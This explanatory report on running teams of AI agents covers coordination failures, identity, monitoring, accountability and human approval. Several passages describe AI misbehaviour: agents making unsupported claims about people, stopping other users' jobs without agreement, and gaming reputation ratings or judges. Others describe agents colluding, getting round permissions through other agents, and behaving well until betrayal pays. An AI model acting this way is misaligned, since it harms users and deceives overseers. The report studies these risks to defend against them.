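The causes differed. With the computing budget, many agents did nothing. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. In the clinic, agents often had the facts but didn't use them. In 80% of the cases where a patient's information arrived over several calls and Opus 5's team missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. Opus 5's agents tended to offer a later day instead of moving a routine appointment.

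The problem in the group orders was timing. The agent that placed the order had been sent the user's request in 94% to 99% of cases, but had it in context when placing the order in only 47% to 67%. Orders honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time when it was in context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it was not. A log of sent messages alone would not show this problem, so the log for the packaging fee also records what information the calculation agent had when it acted.

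Agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support. Paliskara and colleagues found at least one such claim in 58% of the group-order runs with Opus 5 and 53% of those with Sonnet 5. A Claude model identified these claims, and nobody compared its judgments with people's. The exact rates therefore deserve some caution, especially since errors were miscounted in Rodrigues's trip-planning experiment. The group-order study doesn't show that the false claims caused the bad orders. But a false claim about a colleague's wishes is harmful in itself, and an overseer who sees only the finished order won't notice it.

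A good group result can hide other bad behaviour too. With the computing budget, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without agreement about four to seven times per run, while Opus 5 never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, so a company that judged its agents only by the total value of finished work would reward them for interfering.

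Each environment needed its own remedy:

- **Computing budget:** A lead agent told to rank jobs by value improved the results at every team size. With four or eight users, the team even beat the coordinator.
- **Code queue:** Telling a lead and all the other agents the order of priority, and having the lead drop the last item, raised the score to 97%. Opus 5's agents did about as well without a lead once they knew the order.
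- **Clinic:** Opus 5's team rose from 71% to 95% when its instructions ruled out alternatives to a same-day visit, told agents to act on information from other callers, and required them to book before ending the call.
- **Group orders:** Software that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages rescued 73% of Opus 5's failed runs. Simply running them again rescued 46%, and letting only a lead place the order rescued 47%.

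The plain rerun matters because without it the lead would seem to have fixed nearly half the failures. The 95% in the clinic result is compared with the coordinator's original score of 84%, so it doesn't show that a team would beat a coordinator with the same improved instructions.

Having one agent serve everyone may not always be the best choice. In *Org-Agent* (2026), an ordinary agent's score fell by 1.75 points per extra user on a queueing task and by 4.58 on arranging meetings, while a version designed for organisations lost 0.35 and 1.67. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model, so current models may cope much better. A shared agent also sees everyone's information. Reid and colleagues cite tests in which models summarising meetings leaked private information about 40% of the time despite explicit instructions, although those models are also old.

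### Identity, monitoring and responsibility

Reid and colleagues sort agent systems into three kinds by how far a company's control reaches. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations work under agreed rules, and in the third, agents interact in an open environment with no common authority. The contracts team belongs to the first kind until a supplier starts using an agent to answer the team's emails, because the company can't read that agent's log or switch it off. Their report offers a choice of controls rather than prescribing any, because the right choice depends on how serious a failure would be.

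On identity, it suggests giving each running copy of an agent a lasting identifier, linked to a named person who answers for its configuration and behaviour. If two copies of the search agent ran on the same afternoon and one had outdated instructions, a log entry labelled only "search agent" wouldn't show which copy acted. Agents should have their own accounts instead of borrowing an employee's login. Otherwise, when an agent opens a file, the log will show that the employee opened it. The company also needs a way to confirm that a message comes from the agent named as its sender, since another program could pose as a trusted agent.

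*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes separate records for ownership and permission. The ownership record ties an agent to the person responsible for it. A permission is a signed digital document that names the agent, expires on a set date, and can be cancelled earlier if the agent misbehaves. An expiry date is useful even inside one company, because people tend to forget to withdraw access that an agent no longer needs.

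Monitoring depends on how much people can read. If the team answers 4,000 questions a month and a proper review takes five minutes, reviewing every answer would take 333 hours, or about two people's full-time work. One person with 40 hours a month could review 480 answers, or 12%. Reid and colleagues suggest limiting each reviewer's load, and slowing the agents down or adding reviewers when the work exceeds that limit. Software can approve low-risk actions that are easy to undo, which leaves people more time for the rest.

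They also suggest testing the reviewers by slipping answers with known mistakes into the queue. If the contracts desk gets 20 of these in a month and catches 12, its catch rate is 60%, with a 95% interval from about 36% to 81%. The checking rule should then use 60% instead of the 99.5% assumed earlier. If the same staff catch nearly all such mistakes when they have plenty of time, the problem is their workload. The planted answers have to be removed before anyone acts on them.

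The company should decide who is responsible before anything goes wrong. *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) explains why this matters more with agents than with employees. People who misuse authority can lose their jobs or reputations, so they have reason to be careful. When an agent misuses authority, the consequences fall on the people and organisations around it. The paper argues that better-behaved models don't remove this difference, so a company should start by limiting how much an agent can do without review.

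Long chains of delegation make responsibility harder to trace. Say the drafting agent hires an outside translation agent, which passes part of the work to another. Tomašev and colleagues propose that each agent in a chain be responsible for all the work it passes on, and send back a signed report on how it checked that work. At set points, which they call liability firebreaks, an agent would have to either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a person for new authority. An AI agent can't pay damages, so in practice the company that runs it would have to accept the liability. The framework is an untested proposal, and its signed reports are reliable only if the agents check the work well.

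Tomašev and colleagues also warn against putting people into a chain merely to take the blame. The head of procurement can't reasonably answer for a notice unless they have the log, the time to read it and the power to stop the agents.

### Who controls the directory

The directory determines which agents get work and how closely anyone checks them, so a false entry can do more damage than a false answer. Agents shouldn't edit their own entries, and people's edits need limits too. Reid and colleagues recommend adopting a rule from human organisations that nobody should both start and approve an important action. For the contracts team, the builder could propose a change to an entry, and somebody else would approve and sign it. The builder shouldn't be able to delete bad results, even for a good reason such as a faulty test. It is better to mark them as disputed and leave them visible.

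Agents could raise their ratings without getting better. Tomašev and colleagues point out that an agent can do this by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. If the search agent could decline contracts with scanned amendments, its overall success rate would rise from 83% to 98%, even though it still couldn't read scans. Keeping separate records for each task type mostly solves this problem, provided the directory also counts declined tasks. An agent might also write its answers to score well with an automatic judge, or supply instructions that mislead the judge. Agents can give one another good ratings or report false failures by a rival. An agent that can return under a new name can escape its bad record, which is another reason to link each identity to an owner.

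Most of these problems can arise without intent. A training process or an orchestrator that favours highly rated agents may reward the same behaviour. Outcome feedback from outside the team is again the best protection.

Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving agents with good reputations more freedom and less supervision. This is sensible when it means fewer checks on the same kind of work, but much riskier when it means more permissions. An agent that has produced 300 budget figures without a mistake could still have an error rate of about 1%, because an agent with that rate has roughly a 5% chance of getting 300 in a row right. If each wrong figure costs $5, a 1% error rate costs five cents per figure on average. If the company then lets the agent make $20,000 payments and a mistake loses the whole amount, the same error rate costs $200 per payment on average.

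Even that calculation assumes that an agent's record on budgets is evidence of how it will handle payments, which are a different task. An agent with goals of its own might also behave well until the stakes are high enough to make betrayal worthwhile, a risk Reid and colleagues list in dealing with other organisations' agents. The DeepMind framework allows for some of this by distinguishing an agent's general reputation from the trust needed for a particular task. For high-stakes work, it recommends permissions that last only as long as the task, with human approval where appropriate. The contracts team could reasonably let a worse record reduce an agent's permissions automatically, but allow only a person to extend them.

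Agents can also get around permissions by asking one another for help. If the search agent is not allowed to open employment contracts, it could ask a personnel agent that is. If the personnel agent treats the request as approved, the search agent has in effect gained the permission. To prevent this, software should check each sensitive action, at the time it is taken, against the authority of the person who made the original request. An agent that passes on part of a task should pass on only the access that part needs.

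### When a person must decide

According to Tomašev and colleagues, whether an agent should ask a person before acting depends largely on whether the action can be undone. The orchestrator can give a faulty draft memo to another agent to redo, but an agent about to send a termination notice should stop and ask. For the contracts team, a person should approve notices to suppliers, payments above a set amount, any release of confidential documents and any new permission. A person should also decide any kind of case that the directory doesn't cover.

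The list should stay short. People who are constantly asked for approval start to give it by habit, so Chen's argument against maximal checking applies to overseers as well as agents. Tomašev and colleagues suggest making approval harder for the few cases that matter, for example by asking the person to give a reason. The head of procurement might have to enter the fee from the scan instead of clicking "approve". They also recommend giving people some routine work that agents could do, because someone who hasn't read a contract for a year will be poorly prepared to judge a difficult one.

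It is much less clear whether people can tell which agent to trust. Researchers don't appear to have tested directly how well people choose among several agents with different records. Older research on automation, which Tomašev and colleagues and Reid and colleagues both draw on, gives reasons for doubt. People tend to accept automated suggestions too readily and stop forming their own view, but they can also lose trust quickly after an unexpected error. Explanations from the system sometimes help, but a wrong answer can come with a confident explanation.

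Measuring the directory's accuracy, and whether agents share, use and benefit from it, doesn't show whether people can use it, but a company can test that itself. Staff could judge 200 old answers, 40 of them wrong, with half the staff seeing the log and half seeing only the answers. Someone who accepts every answer would be right 80% of the time, so the company should count wrong answers accepted separately from right answers rejected. If staff with the log catch 28 of the 40 mistakes and the others catch 12, the log is helping. If both groups catch 12, a longer log is unlikely to help, and the company would do better to shorten it, put the unchecked parts first, or send fewer answers for review.
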